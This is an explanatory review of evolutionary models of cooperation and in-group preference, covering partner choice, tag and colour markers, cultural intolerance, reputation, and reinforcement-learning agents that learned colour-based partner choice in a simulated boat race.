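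In the proof for the parochial efficient type, an agent of that type gets a utility of 0 from a partner of another type, so any two agents with such partners would leave them and pair with each other. In a stable outcome, agents of this type therefore pair only with each other. If some of these pairs were playing inefficiently, their members would also leave and do better together. All the pairs thus earn *m*, and the type averages *m*/2. Its rivals can pair only with one another, and they can't average more than *m*/2.

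This proof concerns the type's average payoff. One parochial efficient agent may always support and get 2 while its partner always leads and gets 8, and both will be content. Morally constrained selfish agents each secure an expected payoff of at least 5. Selection between types depends only on the averages, so the unequal division within the parochial type doesn't put that type at a disadvantage.

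Morally constrained selfish agents need the coin toss to succeed. In the 2025 version of the model, partners had no shared random signal to coordinate their actions, so an agent on the worse side of an efficient pair of actions could not secure an equal share. Wang and Wu proved that, in this version, no type that ignores its partner's type can prevail if every efficient pair of actions gives the partners unequal payoffs. Parochial efficient agents did well in both versions, so their success depends less on what partners can agree on.

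Only the parochial efficient type has an in-group preference, meaning that it chooses partners because they share its type. It would turn down an efficient agent willing to support it in every round, even though that partner would bring it a payoff of 8. A morally constrained selfish agent would accept, because its preferences don't depend on type and it will partner with anyone who plays efficiently on good enough terms. When types are visible, agents can avoid exploitation by preferring their own kind or by caring about their own share.

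### Populations with several types

Evolution may also produce a lasting mix of types. Wang and Wu call a mix locally evolutionarily dominant if, whenever a small enough group of mutants of any one type enters, every existing type earns at least as much as the mutants in every stable outcome. They assume that mutations are rare and that the population adjusts fully to each one before the next arrives.

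In every stable outcome of such a mix, all types must earn the same on average, all pairs must play efficiently, and partners of different types must expect equal material payoffs. Any mix of morally constrained selfish and parochial efficient types meets these conditions. There are infinitely many parochial efficient types, each of which values only its own members, so a population could consist of several closed groups that all cooperate internally. It could also contain morally constrained selfish agents that pair with other types, and selection would favour neither arrangement.

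Such a mix doesn't require agents to prefer their own type, and they may even prefer a different one. In one of Wang and Wu's examples, two types play a Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | 1 |
| Defect | 5 | 3 |

Agents of types A and B are each efficient towards the other type and selfish towards their own. Two agents of type A would both defect, so each would have a utility of 3. An A and a B both cooperate, and each gets a material payoff of 4. Each adds its partner's payoff to its own, so its utility is 8. If the types are equally common, every A pairs with a B and everyone gets the material payoff of 4.

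A small group of newcomers of a third type can't pair with A or B agents, because those agents already have the highest utility possible. The newcomers have to pair among themselves, where they average at most 4. The balance between A and B also corrects itself. If 60% of the population is A and 40% is B, every B still has an A partner and gets 4, but a third of the A agents have to pair with each other and get 3. Type A therefore averages about 3.67, so B grows until the shares are equal again.

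Each type depends on the other for this success. If B disappeared, A agents could pair only with each other and would all defect, earning 3 each, and parochial efficient newcomers earning 4 would displace them. Still, the example disproves any claim that evolution with partner choice must favour agents that prefer their own kind. A and B agents choose partners by type as firmly as parochial efficient agents do, but each type pairs only with the other. Like the winning types, they play efficiently in the pairs that actually form.

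### Ties, search and assumptions about preferences

Dominance allows ties, so a dominant type won't necessarily take over. In the 2025 version, Wang and Wu explain that they could not require a strict advantage over every rival, because a rival type that keeps to itself and behaves among its own members exactly as the dominant type does must earn the same. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, efficient, morally constrained selfish and parochial efficient agents all cooperate and earn 3, so chance alone would decide how common each type becomes.

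Drift can also bring in a type that others can exploit. Suppose 80% of a population playing the game of supporting and leading are parochial efficient, and efficient agents have drifted up to 19%. The remaining 1% are morally constrained selfish newcomers, each of which leads while an efficient partner supports. The newcomers get 8, the parochial efficient agents 5 and the efficient agents about 4.84. The parochial type now earns less than another type, which can happen even if it dominates any single rival. But its share doesn't fall under the replicator equation, because the population average is also 5, so the newcomers grow entirely at the expense of the efficient agents.

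The assumption that finding a partner takes no time or effort is a more serious limitation. Wang and Wu acknowledge in the 2025 version that real matching involves frictions, and that a population searching for partners might not reach a stable outcome. Suppose an agent can inspect one candidate per round, drawn at random from the whole population, and partnerships last 100 rounds. A parochial efficient type that makes up 1% of the population needs 100 rounds, on average, to find one of its own. In the same Prisoner's Dilemma, it then earns 3 a round while partnered and nothing while searching, for an average of 1.5 a round.

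That is still better than the payoff of about 1 that selfish residents earn, so the type could invade a population of defectors. But if the residents are efficient agents that accept any cooperative partner, they earn almost 3 and the parochial newcomers die out. A morally constrained selfish newcomer would accept the first efficient agent it met and do as well as the residents. Search costs therefore put agents that prefer their own type at a disadvantage when that type is rare and others already cooperate, whereas in the frictionless model the preference does not lower their payoffs.

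Wang and Wu expect that their result for parochial efficient agents may carry over to a model that follows matching and play over time. Two such agents want exactly the same thing, and Ali and Liu's recent work on coalitions in repeated games suggests that partners with fully aligned interests reach the best joint outcome whenever the process is stable. This would address the concern that agents may not reach a stable outcome, but not the concern about search costs.

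The model also assumes that mutation can produce every type used in the proofs, including types whose utility depends on the partner's type. Parochial efficient agents are of this kind, as are the A and B agents that prefer each other. The argument against selfishness does not require such types. In the game of supporting and leading, morally constrained selfish agents would leave selfish partners and average 5 together, while the selfish agents got 3. But morally constrained agents have to know both partners' payoffs well enough to recognise an efficient pair of actions, and they must treat a pair that falls slightly short as worthless.

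*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* criticises the indirect evolutionary approach more broadly. Models of this kind usually assume that agents always play an equilibrium given their preferences, and dropping that assumption can undermine the finding that selection favours concern for others. Wang and Wu's results depend only partly on the assumption, because the total payoff available limits what a rival can earn however the rival chooses its actions. But an agent that followed a fixed rule, such as pairing only with its own type and tossing a coin for the roles, would earn as much as a parochial efficient agent without caring about anyone's payoff. The model therefore explains the persistence of this behaviour better than the motive behind it.

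Wang and Wu suggest looking for these motives in people through an experiment in which participants discuss how they intend to play and form pairs by mutual consent. Once the pairs have settled, the researchers would measure how much each person values efficiency in choices that affect a current partner and in identical choices that affect someone else. More weight on efficiency with partners would fit parochial efficient preferences, but it would also fit loyalty to a person who has cooperated before, so the experiment would also need to include strangers of the participant's own type.

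## How group markers come to guide cooperation in evolving populations

Agents can rarely see each other's preferences as directly as they do in Wang and Wu's model, and more often see a colour, an accent or a style of dress. Group markers like these have no effect on payoffs, so they can guide cooperation only if the agents that carry them behave differently from the rest. Evolution can create such a difference by chance, strengthen it for a while and then destroy it.

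### How a colour comes to predict helping

Suppose a population has ten green agents and ten red ones. In each round, every agent gets one chance to help another agent, drawn at random. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 3. Some agents help anyone of their own colour and nobody else, and the others never help. By chance, nine green agents are helpers but only one red agent is. The average payoffs per round are as follows.

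| | Helpers | Non-helpers | Whole colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green (9 helpers, 1 non-helper) | 0.79 | 1.42 | 0.85 |
| Red (1 helper, 9 non-helpers) | −0.47 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

Within each colour, helpers earn less than non-helpers. But across the population, helpers average 0.66 and non-helpers 0.28, because most helpers are green and receive help from other green agents. If offspring inherit their parent's colour and rule, green agents and helping both become more common.

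The green non-helper earns the most because it receives help from nine agents and gives none. Its offspring are also green, so as they multiply, green becomes a worse predictor of helping, until green helpers no longer earn more than the rest of the population. Helping can then recover only if helpers happen to be concentrated in another colour.

The colours in this example affect who helps whom, but agents meet at random rather than choosing partners, so cooperators are no more likely than defectors to meet a cooperator.

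### Helping agents with a similar tag

Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, simulated this process with a marker called a tag. Each agent inherits a tolerance and a tag, which is a number between 0 and 1. It helps another agent if their tags differ by no more than its tolerance. In each generation, each of the 100 agents gets three chances to help a randomly drawn agent. Helping lowers the helper's score by 0.1 and raises the recipient's by 1. The program then compares every agent with another random agent and gives an offspring to whichever scored higher. One offspring in ten gets a new random tag, and one in ten gets a slightly different tolerance.

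Over 30 runs of 30,000 generations, agents helped in 73.6% of cases. They had no memory and knew nothing about each other's past behaviour, so they weren't returning favours or rewarding good reputations.

In a typical run, tolerance fell at first, because intolerant agents received help from tolerant ones and gave less in return. By generation 70, the helping rate had fallen from 67% to 43%. Small groups of agents with similar tags then spread until 75–80% of the population had tags close enough for them to help one another.

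A dominant group of this kind doesn't last. Its members meet few outsiders with similar tags, so they lose little by being more tolerant, and their average tolerance drifts upwards. Eventually a mutant appears with a tag close enough to theirs to get their help, but a tolerance too low to return it. Its descendants take over, and since they inherit the same tag, they help one another. The helping rate drops during the takeover and then recovers. *Minimal model for tag-based cooperation*, which solves a simplified version mathematically, finds that these swings in tolerance occur only if random changes turn intolerant agents into tolerant ones more often than the reverse.

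The 73.6% helping rate depends heavily on some of the settings. With one or two chances to help per generation instead of three, agents helped less than 5% of the time. Raising the amount a helper loses from 0.1 to 0.3 made almost no difference, but the rate fell to 25% at 0.5 and to 2% at 0.6. The rate also depends on how agents reproduce. When Riolo and colleagues let agents copy a better scorer with a probability proportional to its lead, a single chance to help per generation produced a rate of 49%.

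### Agents that couldn't refuse their own kind

Tolerance in these simulations can't fall below zero, and an agent with zero tolerance still helps anyone whose tag is identical to its own. Roberts and Sherratt (2002) pointed out in *Does similarity breed cooperation?* that most agents therefore had to help each other, because up to 97% of the population shared one tag. They repeated the simulations but let tolerance fall just below zero, so that an agent could refuse everyone. The helping rate dropped from 73.6% to 1.48%.

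Once agents can refuse to help others with the same tag, two agents that share a tag face an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. The tag no longer predicts whether an agent will help, because agents can share a tag without sharing the habit of helping. Roberts and Sherratt conclude that cooperation based on similarity was a rule built into the model, not a result of it.

In a published reply, Riolo and colleagues confirmed the new figure but rejected the conclusion. They found that cooperation returned when mutation was less biased towards agents that never help. In the version with the lower limit, about 5% of the offspring of zero-tolerance agents never help, so a helpful group has little time to grow before such agents appear within it. Cooperation also emerged when a separate inherited trait determined whether an agent ever helped, although the amount of cooperation depended on many factors.

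Both sides accept that refusers can invade any group of helpers with the same tag. They disagree about whether new helpful groups form faster than old ones collapse, which depends on how often mutation produces refusers. The objection therefore seems right that the original 73.6% is a poor guide to populations in which agents can refuse anyone, but it doesn't show that tags can never support cooperation.

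### Colours among neighbours

In *Evolution of contingent altruism when cooperation is expensive*, Hammond and Axelrod (2006) allow agents from the start to refuse to help others of their own colour. Each agent inherits one of four colours, a rule for whether to help its own colour, and a separate rule for whether to help other colours. Each trait mutates independently 0.5% of the time. Agents that help only their own colour, often called ethnocentric, compete with agents that help everyone, nobody or only other colours.

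In the main version, agents live on a 50-by-50 grid, where each site has four neighbours. In each period, a random newcomer arrives and every agent decides whether to help each of its neighbours. An agent starts the period with a 12% chance of reproducing. Each act of help lowers the helper's chance by one percentage point and raises the recipient's by three. Offspring can live only in an empty site next to their parent, and each agent has a 10% chance of dying.

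The researchers also ran the model without colours, without the grid, and without either. The table gives averages from the end of ten runs of 2,000 periods.

| | Agents that help everyone or their own colour | Chances to help that agents took |
|---|---|---|
| Random meetings, no colours | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| Random meetings, four colours | 22.0% | 14.5% |
| Neighbours only, no colours | 74.4% | 75.3% |
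| Neighbours only, four colours | 89.0% | 74.2% |

When agents had colours and interacted with their neighbours, about 76% helped only their own colour and 13% helped everyone. If selection had made no difference, each of the four strategies would have made up about 25% of the population. When agents had colours but met at random, fewer than one in five helped only their own colour. Favouring one's own colour therefore became common only when agents interacted and reproduced locally.

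Local reproduction matters because it surrounds agents with their relatives. Suppose an agent has two neighbours of its own colour and two of another, and all four help only their own colour. If the agent does the same, it gives and receives help twice, and its chance of reproducing rises from 12% to 16%. If it helps everyone, its chance is 14%, because helping the other two neighbours lowers its chance and they give nothing back. If it helps nobody, its chance is 18%.

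But an agent that never helps has its offspring next to it, and they usually inherit its behaviour. As they replace the helpers around them, they receive less help, and in a patch with no helpers of their colour each has only a 12% chance of reproducing. Neighbouring helpers of another colour can then take over the patch. When agents meet at random, by contrast, the offspring of non-helpers can go on exploiting helpers throughout the population.

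The last two rows of the table show that colours hardly changed how much agents helped when the cost of helping was low. *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports more cooperation when the model has no groups, and argues that this contradicts the supposed link between ethnocentrism and cooperation. But when the cost was two thirds of the benefit instead of one third, colours raised the share of chances to help that agents took from 14% to 56%. Helpers could make up at least half the population until the cost reached 47% of the benefit without colours, or 78% with them.

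Hammond and Axelrod's agents can't choose their partners. An agent can withhold help, but it can't move away, cut off a neighbour or look for a better partner. Similar agents end up near each other only because offspring live near their parents. In the earlier tag simulations, agents met entirely at random.

Nevertheless, most agents in the grid model end up with an in-group preference, because they inherit a rule to help agents of their own colour whatever those agents have done. Selection favours the rule because neighbours of the same colour are likely to be relatives and to help in return. The agents don't check whether this is still true, so they would keep favouring their colour for some time after it stopped predicting either. If agents could recognise relatives directly, selection would probably favour helping based on kinship instead, since help based on colour sometimes goes to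 unrelated agents.

### When dealing with another culture is costly

A marker can also become linked to behaviour without any agent responding to it. *The interplay of cultural intolerance and action-assortativity for the emergence of cooperation* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and Wu, 2018) models a population divided into two cultures. Agents adjust whether they cooperate, but they can't treat the two cultures differently. With probability *p*, an agent meets someone who acts as it does, and otherwise someone at random. Partners from different cultures each lose an amount *d*, perhaps because they speak different languages or dislike each other. Culture therefore affects payoffs directly, unlike a group marker in the strict sense.

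If *d* were 0, everyone would cooperate when *p* exceeded *c*/*b* and defect when it was lower, which is the familiar condition *r* × *b* > *c*. With a positive *d*, agents also have a reason to act like the rest of their culture. Suppose everyone in one culture cooperates and everyone in the other defects. An agent of the cooperating culture that defected would be sorted towards the other culture more often and pay *d* more often. Its gain from cooperating is therefore

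*p* × (*b* + *d*) − *c*.

An agent of the defecting culture would meet the other culture more often if it cooperated, so it would gain only *p* × (*b* − *d*) − *c*. The division is stable if *p* lies between *c*/(*b* + *d*) and *c*/(*b* − *d*), because cooperating then brings a net gain to agents of the cooperating culture and a net loss to agents of the defecting culture.

The other two thresholds depend on *β*, the larger culture's share of the population. Universal defection is stable up to *p* = *c*/(*b* + *βd*), and universal cooperation is stable from *p* = *c*/(*b* − *βd*). The results below use *b* = 3, *c* = 1, *d* = 1 and a larger culture that makes up 60% of the population.

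| Sorting by action (*p*) | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Everyone defects |
| 0.25 to 0.28 | Everyone defects, or one culture cooperates |
| 0.28 to 0.42 | One culture cooperates and the other defects |
| 0.42 to 0.50 | Everyone cooperates, or one culture cooperates |
| Above 0.50 | Everyone cooperates |

Intolerance can therefore increase cooperation where sorting is weak and reduce it where sorting is strong. If mixing were free, everyone would defect at *p* = 0.3 and cooperate at *p* = 0.4. With *d* = 1, one culture cooperates at *p* = 0.3, and one defects at *p* = 0.4.

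A divided population can have a higher average payoff than one in which everybody cooperates. If *d* = 2 and *p* = 0.9, the average is 1.10 when only the larger culture cooperates and 1.04 when everyone does, because the division prevents most of the meetings that reduce payoffs. Both averages are well below the payoff of 2 that everyone would get if all cooperated and there were no intolerance.

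Bilancini and colleagues suggest partner choice as one source of the sorting, though they do not model it. People may keep or leave partners based on how those partners act, while anti-discrimination laws prevent them from choosing by culture. The result would look like a preference for one's own culture even though nobody had chosen partners by culture. If agents also meet members of their own culture more often for some other reason, such as where they live, intolerance has less effect on behaviour because they have fewer meetings with other cultures to avoid.

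### Sorting by whom an agent helps

Bilancini, Boncinelli and Tampieri (2021), in *Strategy Assortativity and the Evolution of Parochialism*, remove the cost of mixing and let agents see which group a partner belongs to. An agent can cooperate with everyone, with its own group only, with the other group only, or with nobody. Sorting now depends on an agent's whole rule. With probability *p*, an agent meets someone with the same rule, for example "cooperate with Christians but not with Muslims", which a member of either group might follow. Otherwise it meets someone at random.

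General cooperation never survives in this model, however strong the sorting. If a Christian cooperates only with Christians and sorting pairs her with someone who follows the same rule, that partner always cooperates with her, whatever his group. She therefore receives as much help as someone who cooperates with everyone, but gives up nothing to help Muslims.

Parochial cooperation, meaning cooperation with one's own group only, does have to compete with refusing everyone. Suppose only members of one group follow its parochial rule, and let *β* now be that group's share of the population. A sorted meeting then gives a parochial agent *b* − *c*. In a random meeting, it pays *c* whenever it meets its own group, which happens with probability *β*, and it receives no more help than an agent that refuses everyone. The gain from being parochial is therefore

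*p* × (*b* − *c*) − (1 − *p*) × *β* × *c*,

which is positive when *p* exceeds *βc*/(*b* − (1 − *β*)*c*). The paper's own version of this threshold has a plus where this one has a minus, apparently by mistake, since its payoff formulas lead to the minus. In either version, the threshold is higher for a larger group.

With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, a group with 60% of the population becomes parochial if *p* exceeds about 0.23, and a group with 40% does so if *p* exceeds about 0.17. At *p* = 0.2, members of the smaller group cooperate with one another and everyone in the larger group defects, so agents cooperate in about 21% of cases. At *p* = 0.3, both groups are parochial and agents cooperate in about 66% of cases.

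Bilancini and colleagues suggest that dividing a large group into subcultures could therefore increase cooperation. If the 60% group in our example split into two equal parts, each would need a *p* of only about 0.13 to be parochial. At *p* = 0.2, all three groups would be parochial, and cooperation would rise from 21% to about 47%. Dividing a group that is already parochial reduces cooperation, because agents then meet fewer members of their own group at random.

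The two models reach different conclusions about general cooperation because they sort agents by different things. When sorting depends on actions alone, an agent that defects meets more defectors, which can be enough to make cooperating with everyone worthwhile. When sorting depends on an agent's whole rule, a parochial agent can refuse outsiders without getting worse partners. Agents that leave partners who defect against them sort by actions. If they also know whom a possible partner has helped, and seek out those who help only their group, the sorting becomes more like the 2021 model's.

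### Markers that are often wrong

In practice, a marker will predict preferences or behaviour only imperfectly. *Labelling, homophily and preference evolution* (Wu, 2020) studies a population in which agents can't see each other's preferences but tend to meet others with the same label, such as a language, a custom or a place of origin. It shows that the accuracy of the labels and the strength of this tendency interact to shape which preferences evolve.

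A simple case shows how large this effect can be. Suppose half the agents are cooperators and half are defectors, and a proportion *a* of each type has the label usually associated with it. With probability *h*, an agent meets someone with its own label, and otherwise it meets someone at random. The assortativity between cooperators and defectors is then

*r* = *h* × (2*a* − 1)².

The bracket is squared because either partner's label may be wrong. If agents meet only partners with their own label, *r* is 0.64 when labels are right 90% of the time, but only 0.16 when they are right 70% of the time. Cooperators need an *r* above one third when *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, so even with complete sorting by label, labels must be right about 79% of the time. If only half of all meetings are sorted by label, 90% accuracy is slightly too low.

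Cooperation can therefore collapse well before a marker becomes useless. A marker that is right 70% of the time still helps an agent choose between two strangers, but it doesn't sort the population well enough for cooperators to earn more than defectors. Defectors who adopt the cooperators' marker make it even less accurate.

### Judging strangers by their group

A marker can also matter when agents know more about members of their own group than about outsiders. Suppose agents help those with good records but know individual records only within their own group. They judge an outsider by how its group has behaved overall.

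Suppose that in a group of 50, each unjustified refusal eventually causes someone to lose an act of help worth 3. An agent that refuses a member of its own group saves 1 but damages its own record, so it loses the 3 itself. If it refuses an outsider, it also saves 1, but it damages the reputation of all 50 members of its group, so its own share of the loss is only 0.06. An agent therefore gains by refusing outsiders but not by refusing members of its own group.

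The same calculation applies once the groups have stopped helping each other. An agent that helps an outsider gives up 1 unit of payoff and gets back about 0.06 through its group's improved reputation, so the groups continue to refuse each other. This favouritism is stable as long as agents don't lose standing within their own group for refusing outsiders. If they did, each agent would again bear the full loss from its own refusals, and help between groups could survive.

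Groups can also come to favour their own members while judging everyone individually and by the same standard, if each group shares its information only internally. Suppose each group keeps a list of everyone's standing. An agent is in good standing if, in its last encounter, it helped somebody in good standing or refused somebody in bad standing. Suppose the blue list then mistakenly puts an orange agent in bad standing, while the orange list still has that agent in good standing. A blue agent that refuses to help the orange agent will be in good standing on the blue list but in bad standing on the orange one. Orange agents will then refuse to help the blue agent, which puts them in bad standing on the blue list.

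If 1% of new entries are wrong and everyone begins in good standing, then after 50 updates each list has 99% of its own group in good standing but only about 57% of the other group, and that share keeps falling towards 50%. Agents therefore help nearly everyone in their own group but eventually only half of outsiders.

An agent has little reason to ignore its own group's list. If half its encounters are within its group, an agent that refuses an outsider in good standing saves 1 but loses about 1.5 in expected help from its own group before its next move. However, the agents don't value their own group, and the difference in treatment would disappear if the two groups combined their lists.

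### Choosing partners by an arbitrary symbol

Efferson, Lalive and Fehr (2008), in *The coevolution of cultural groups and ingroup favoritism*, tested whether a meaningless symbol could come to guide people's choice of partners. Participants played a coordination game, in which partners do well if they behave alike, and could seek partners who displayed the same symbol they did. Agents in the tag simulations lacked this form of partner choice.

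The symbols meant nothing at first, and they became accurate predictors of behaviour only when participants were free to choose and change them and differed in some important way that others couldn't see. Participants then strongly favoured partners with their own symbol. They showed less favouritism when the symbols didn't become accurate predictors.

A symbol is more likely to remain accurate when people need to coordinate. Suppose 90% of people with a triangle follow one custom and 90% of people with a circle follow another. Someone who follows the triangle custom will coordinate with 90% of the people who display triangles but only 10% of those who display circles, so displaying a circle would attract the wrong partners. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, however, a defector gains by displaying the cooperators' symbol. The experiment is therefore good evidence that arbitrary symbols can help people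 who want to coordinate, but weaker evidence that they can protect cooperators from exploitation.

The participants' favouritism seems to be at least partly statistical discrimination, since they showed less of it when a shared symbol didn't predict a partner's behaviour. Any favouritism that remained would need another explanation, such as an in-group preference.

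## How learners come to choose partners by group

In the experiment by Efferson, Lalive and Fehr, people favoured partners with their own symbol once the symbols had come to predict behaviour well. A learning agent can learn whether a marker is worth following only from the rewards its choices bring. To study this, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues trained agents on a simulated boat race, in populations where colour predicted behaviour to varying degrees. They then tested the agents in populations where colour did not predict behaviour.

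### A Stag Hunt on a river

Six players start on a river bank, and each boat needs two rowers. Before every race, the players have some time to approach a boat or a partner. Once two players are behind a boat's barrier, nobody else can join them, but either can leave and try another boat. Players earn points by collecting apples along the river and on the far bank, so it helps to cross quickly. Anyone who fails to cross in time is out for the rest of the episode.

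A player in a boat can cooperate by paddling or defect by flailing. If both players paddle, the boat moves one cell every three time steps. If either flails, the boat has a 10% chance of moving, and a partner who is paddling loses half a point. When three of the other five players were paddlers, a paddler earned about 800 points over eight races and a flailer about 490. When few of the others paddled, flailing earned more, as in any Stag Hunt.

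Every player is purple or teal and wears a badge, a pattern of four pixels that identifies it. Because badges change between episodes and colours don't, an agent can learn over many episodes that purple players tend to paddle, but it has to learn about individuals again in each episode. Colour is also easier to see than the badge.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues first trained a set of partners, which they call bots, with large extra rewards for either paddling or flailing. They then froze the bots, which stopped learning and kept rowing the same way. Each community had 20 bots, ten of them purple and ten of them paddlers. In the most biased communities, all the paddlers had the same colour. In the unbiased one, each colour had five paddlers and five flailers. The other communities had splits in between, such as six and four, which made eleven communities in all.

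A new agent then trained in one of these communities, playing each episode with five bots drawn at random. The researchers trained purple and teal learners in every community, in episodes of either two or eight races. They used two learning algorithms, each with and without an LSTM, a network component that carries information forward in time. A learner with an LSTM could in principle remember the badges of bots that had paddled. After training, each learner played 50 test episodes with unfamiliar bots whose colour was unrelated to their behaviour.

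### What an agent gains by looking past colour

The researchers also calculated what an agent could earn by choosing partners in four ways. A "visual unconditional" agent picks partners of one colour and always cooperates. A "visual reciprocator" also picks by colour but leaves partners that defect. An "aware reciprocator" picks by colour only in the first race, while it watches how everybody rows, and then picks known cooperators. An "omniscient" agent knows from the start who cooperates, so its earnings are an upper limit.

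Suppose an agent scores 3 when it and its partner both cooperate and 0 when it cooperates with a defector, and a partner picked by colour cooperates with probability *p*. Over *k* races, the visual unconditional agent scores 3*pk* on average, the aware reciprocator 3(*k* − 1) + 3*p*, and the omniscient agent 3*k*. The earlier formula for searching in a fixed pool gives the visual reciprocator's total.

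| Way of choosing | 2 races, *p* = 50% | 8 races, *p* = 50% | 8 races, *p* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual unconditional | 3 | 12 | 21.6 |
| Visual reciprocator | 3.75 | 21.0 | 23.7 |
| Aware reciprocator | 4.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Omniscient | 6 | 24 | 24 |

When *p* is 50%, an agent that ignores its partners' behaviour over eight races earns half of what it could. An agent can recover most of that loss by leaving partners that defect, even if it doesn't watch anyone else. With only two races, even the aware reciprocator earns well below the maximum, because it makes half of its choices before it knows anything.

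In the last column, the preferred colour cooperates 90% of the time. An agent that looks only at colour then earns 21.6, about 2 less than one that watches everyone. When a marker is reliable, learning to judge individuals adds little reward, so an agent trained with such a marker may be badly prepared for a population where the marker is useless.

### How much the learners used colour

To measure what the learners did, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues counted how often each one shared a boat with each kind of bot. If PC is the number of rides with purple cooperators, TD the number with teal defectors, and so on, their discrimination index is

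|PC − TC| + |PD − TD| − |PC − PD| − |TC − TD|.

The first two terms compare colours and the last two compare behaviours. Suppose in the last race of 50 episodes, a learner rides 20 times each with purple cooperators and purple defectors, and five times each with teal cooperators and teal defectors. Its index is 15 + 15 − 0 − 0, or 30. If it instead rides 20 times with the cooperators of each colour and five times with the defectors of each, its index is −30.

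An agent that always seeks one colour scores between 28 and 48 in 95% of simulations, and one that always finds cooperators scores between −48 and −28. An agent that chooses at random scores between −10 and 10. A learner that doesn't choose at random can also score zero if it favours a colour and a behaviour equally, for example by taking 20 rides with purple cooperators and ten with each of the other kinds.

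The learners' average scores in the unbiased tests were as follows.

| | First race | Last race |
|---|---|---|
| 2 races, no memory | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| 2 races, with memory | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| 8 races, no memory | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| 8 races, with memory | 6.8 | 4.6 |

By the last race, learners with memory had come to rely less on colour relative to behaviour, while those without memory had come to rely on it more. This contrast appeared in both short and long episodes, which makes it more convincing than either change alone. Learners trained for eight races also relied less on colour from the first race than those trained for two. A bad first partner spoils half of a two-race episode but only an eighth of an eight-race one, so learners in the longer episodes may have had less reason to learn a colour rule.

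The averages are hard to interpret because they combine learners from all eleven communities. Learners from the unbiased community scored slightly below zero in the last race, while those from very biased communities always scored above zero, often nearly as high as an agent that chooses only by colour. An average of 4.6 for learners with memory therefore doesn't mean that a typical one had almost stopped using colour. Nor does it mean that they chose at random. A score within 10 of zero is consistent with random choice for a single learner, but the average for dozens of random choosers should be much closer to zero.

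We can be more confident that none of the learners came close to the score of an agent that picks cooperators, even with memory and eight races. This surprised the researchers, since a learner could see everybody's badge and rowing. They conclude that all the learners behaved more like the visual unconditional agent than like either reciprocator.

Learning to rely on colour can't fully explain why learners failed to track individuals. In the unbiased community colour was useless, and the table above suggests that tracking individuals could have nearly doubled a learner's earnings. Yet learners from that community scored only slightly below zero. These agents apparently found it too hard to learn to tell badges apart, link them to how a boat moved and remember the result until the next race. Where colour was useful, learners came to rely on it because it was easier to learn.

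The learners' rowing is weak evidence that they noticed what their partners did. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues report that learners mostly paddled, but flailed or stopped rowing when their partner was a defector. However, in the first race, the correlation between a learner's flailing and its partner's was only 0.26 and 0.21 for the two kinds of learner without memory, and 0.07 or less for those with memory.

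### Why the response to bias was gradual

In theory, a small bias should have the same effect as a large one. If six of ten purple bots cooperate and only four of ten teal bots do, an agent with no other information should always choose purple, which gives it a cooperator 60% of the time. If it chose purple in only 60% of races, it would get a cooperator 52% of the time. The researchers therefore expected the index to jump as soon as the learners could detect any bias. Instead, it rose roughly linearly with the training community's bias.

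They suggest that the learners were hedging, because each episode contained only five bots and the better colour varied. With the six-to-four split, a randomly drawn purple bot cooperates while a randomly drawn teal one defects in 36% of cases, and the reverse is true in 16%. But always choosing purple still gives a better average than hedging. A weak learning signal seems to me a more likely explanation. With payoffs of 3 and 0, choosing purple gains an average of 0.6 per race over choosing teal in that community, compared with 2.4 when the split is nine to one. A smaller gain is harder for a learner to distinguish from chance.

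Whichever explanation is right, the gradual response has a practical advantage, because any reduction in the bias in their training made learners in the boat race discriminate less. The theory predicted that reducing the bias would change nothing until almost none was left.

### The colour that cooperated

Learners trained in the unbiased community, where both colours behaved alike, showed no sign of an in-group preference, since their scores in the last race were slightly below zero. Training in a community where one colour cooperated more made learners choose by colour, but the more cooperative colour was the learner's own in only half the cases. A purple learner trained with cooperative teal bots, for example, had good reason to look for teal partners.

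The index can't show which colour a learner preferred, because it ignores the sign of each difference. A purple learner that always picks purple scores the same as one that always picks teal. The evidence for statistical discrimination comes from comparing communities. The tests also came straight after training, so the learners had no chance to adjust to the new population. They kept using colour after it had stopped being useful, and more training among unbiased partners might have changed this.

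The bots couldn't respond to anything the learner did, so a purple paddler would keep paddling even if nobody wanted it as a partner. In a population where every agent learns, being avoided could change an agent's behavior.

### False impressions of equal groups

In the biased communities, colour did predict cooperation. But a learner can also come to avoid a group that cooperates as often as any other. Suppose two groups each cooperate 70% of the time, and a learner tries one member of each. There is a 42% chance (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) that one cooperates and the other doesn't. If the learner then deals only with the group whose member cooperated, its estimate for that group settles at about 70%, while its estimate for the other stays at zero. It never learns that the groups are equal, because it collects no more evidence about the one it avoids.

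*Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (Denrell, 2005) showed how this kind of sampling can explain several biases in people's impressions of one another. People are more likely to go on seeing someone they like, so later meetings may correct a good first impression, but a bad one tends to last because it prevents those meetings.

Across a population, these errors lower the average estimate. If many learners each meet one member of a group that cooperates 70% of the time, the 30% who meet a defector leave with an estimate of zero. The rest keep interacting with the group, and their estimates settle at 70%. The average estimate is therefore 0.7 × 70%, or 49%, which is well below the group's true rate. Denrell adds that negative impressions are more likely to change among people who are frequently exposed to others.

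Occasional random choices help only slowly. If the learner's estimate is a simple average, a group that failed once needs at least three successes in a row to reach 75% and overtake a group estimated at 70%. A learner that tries the avoided group in 5% of rounds needs 60 rounds on average to meet it three times, and the chance that all three members cooperate is 34%.

A more careful method of exploring can produce the same sort of error. In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes*, Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) simulated an agent that chose among four groups 40 times. Members of every group helped 90% of the time. The agent used Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance searching for better options against using known ones. It keeps a range of plausible success rates for each group, draws one value at random from each range, and picks the group with the highest draw.

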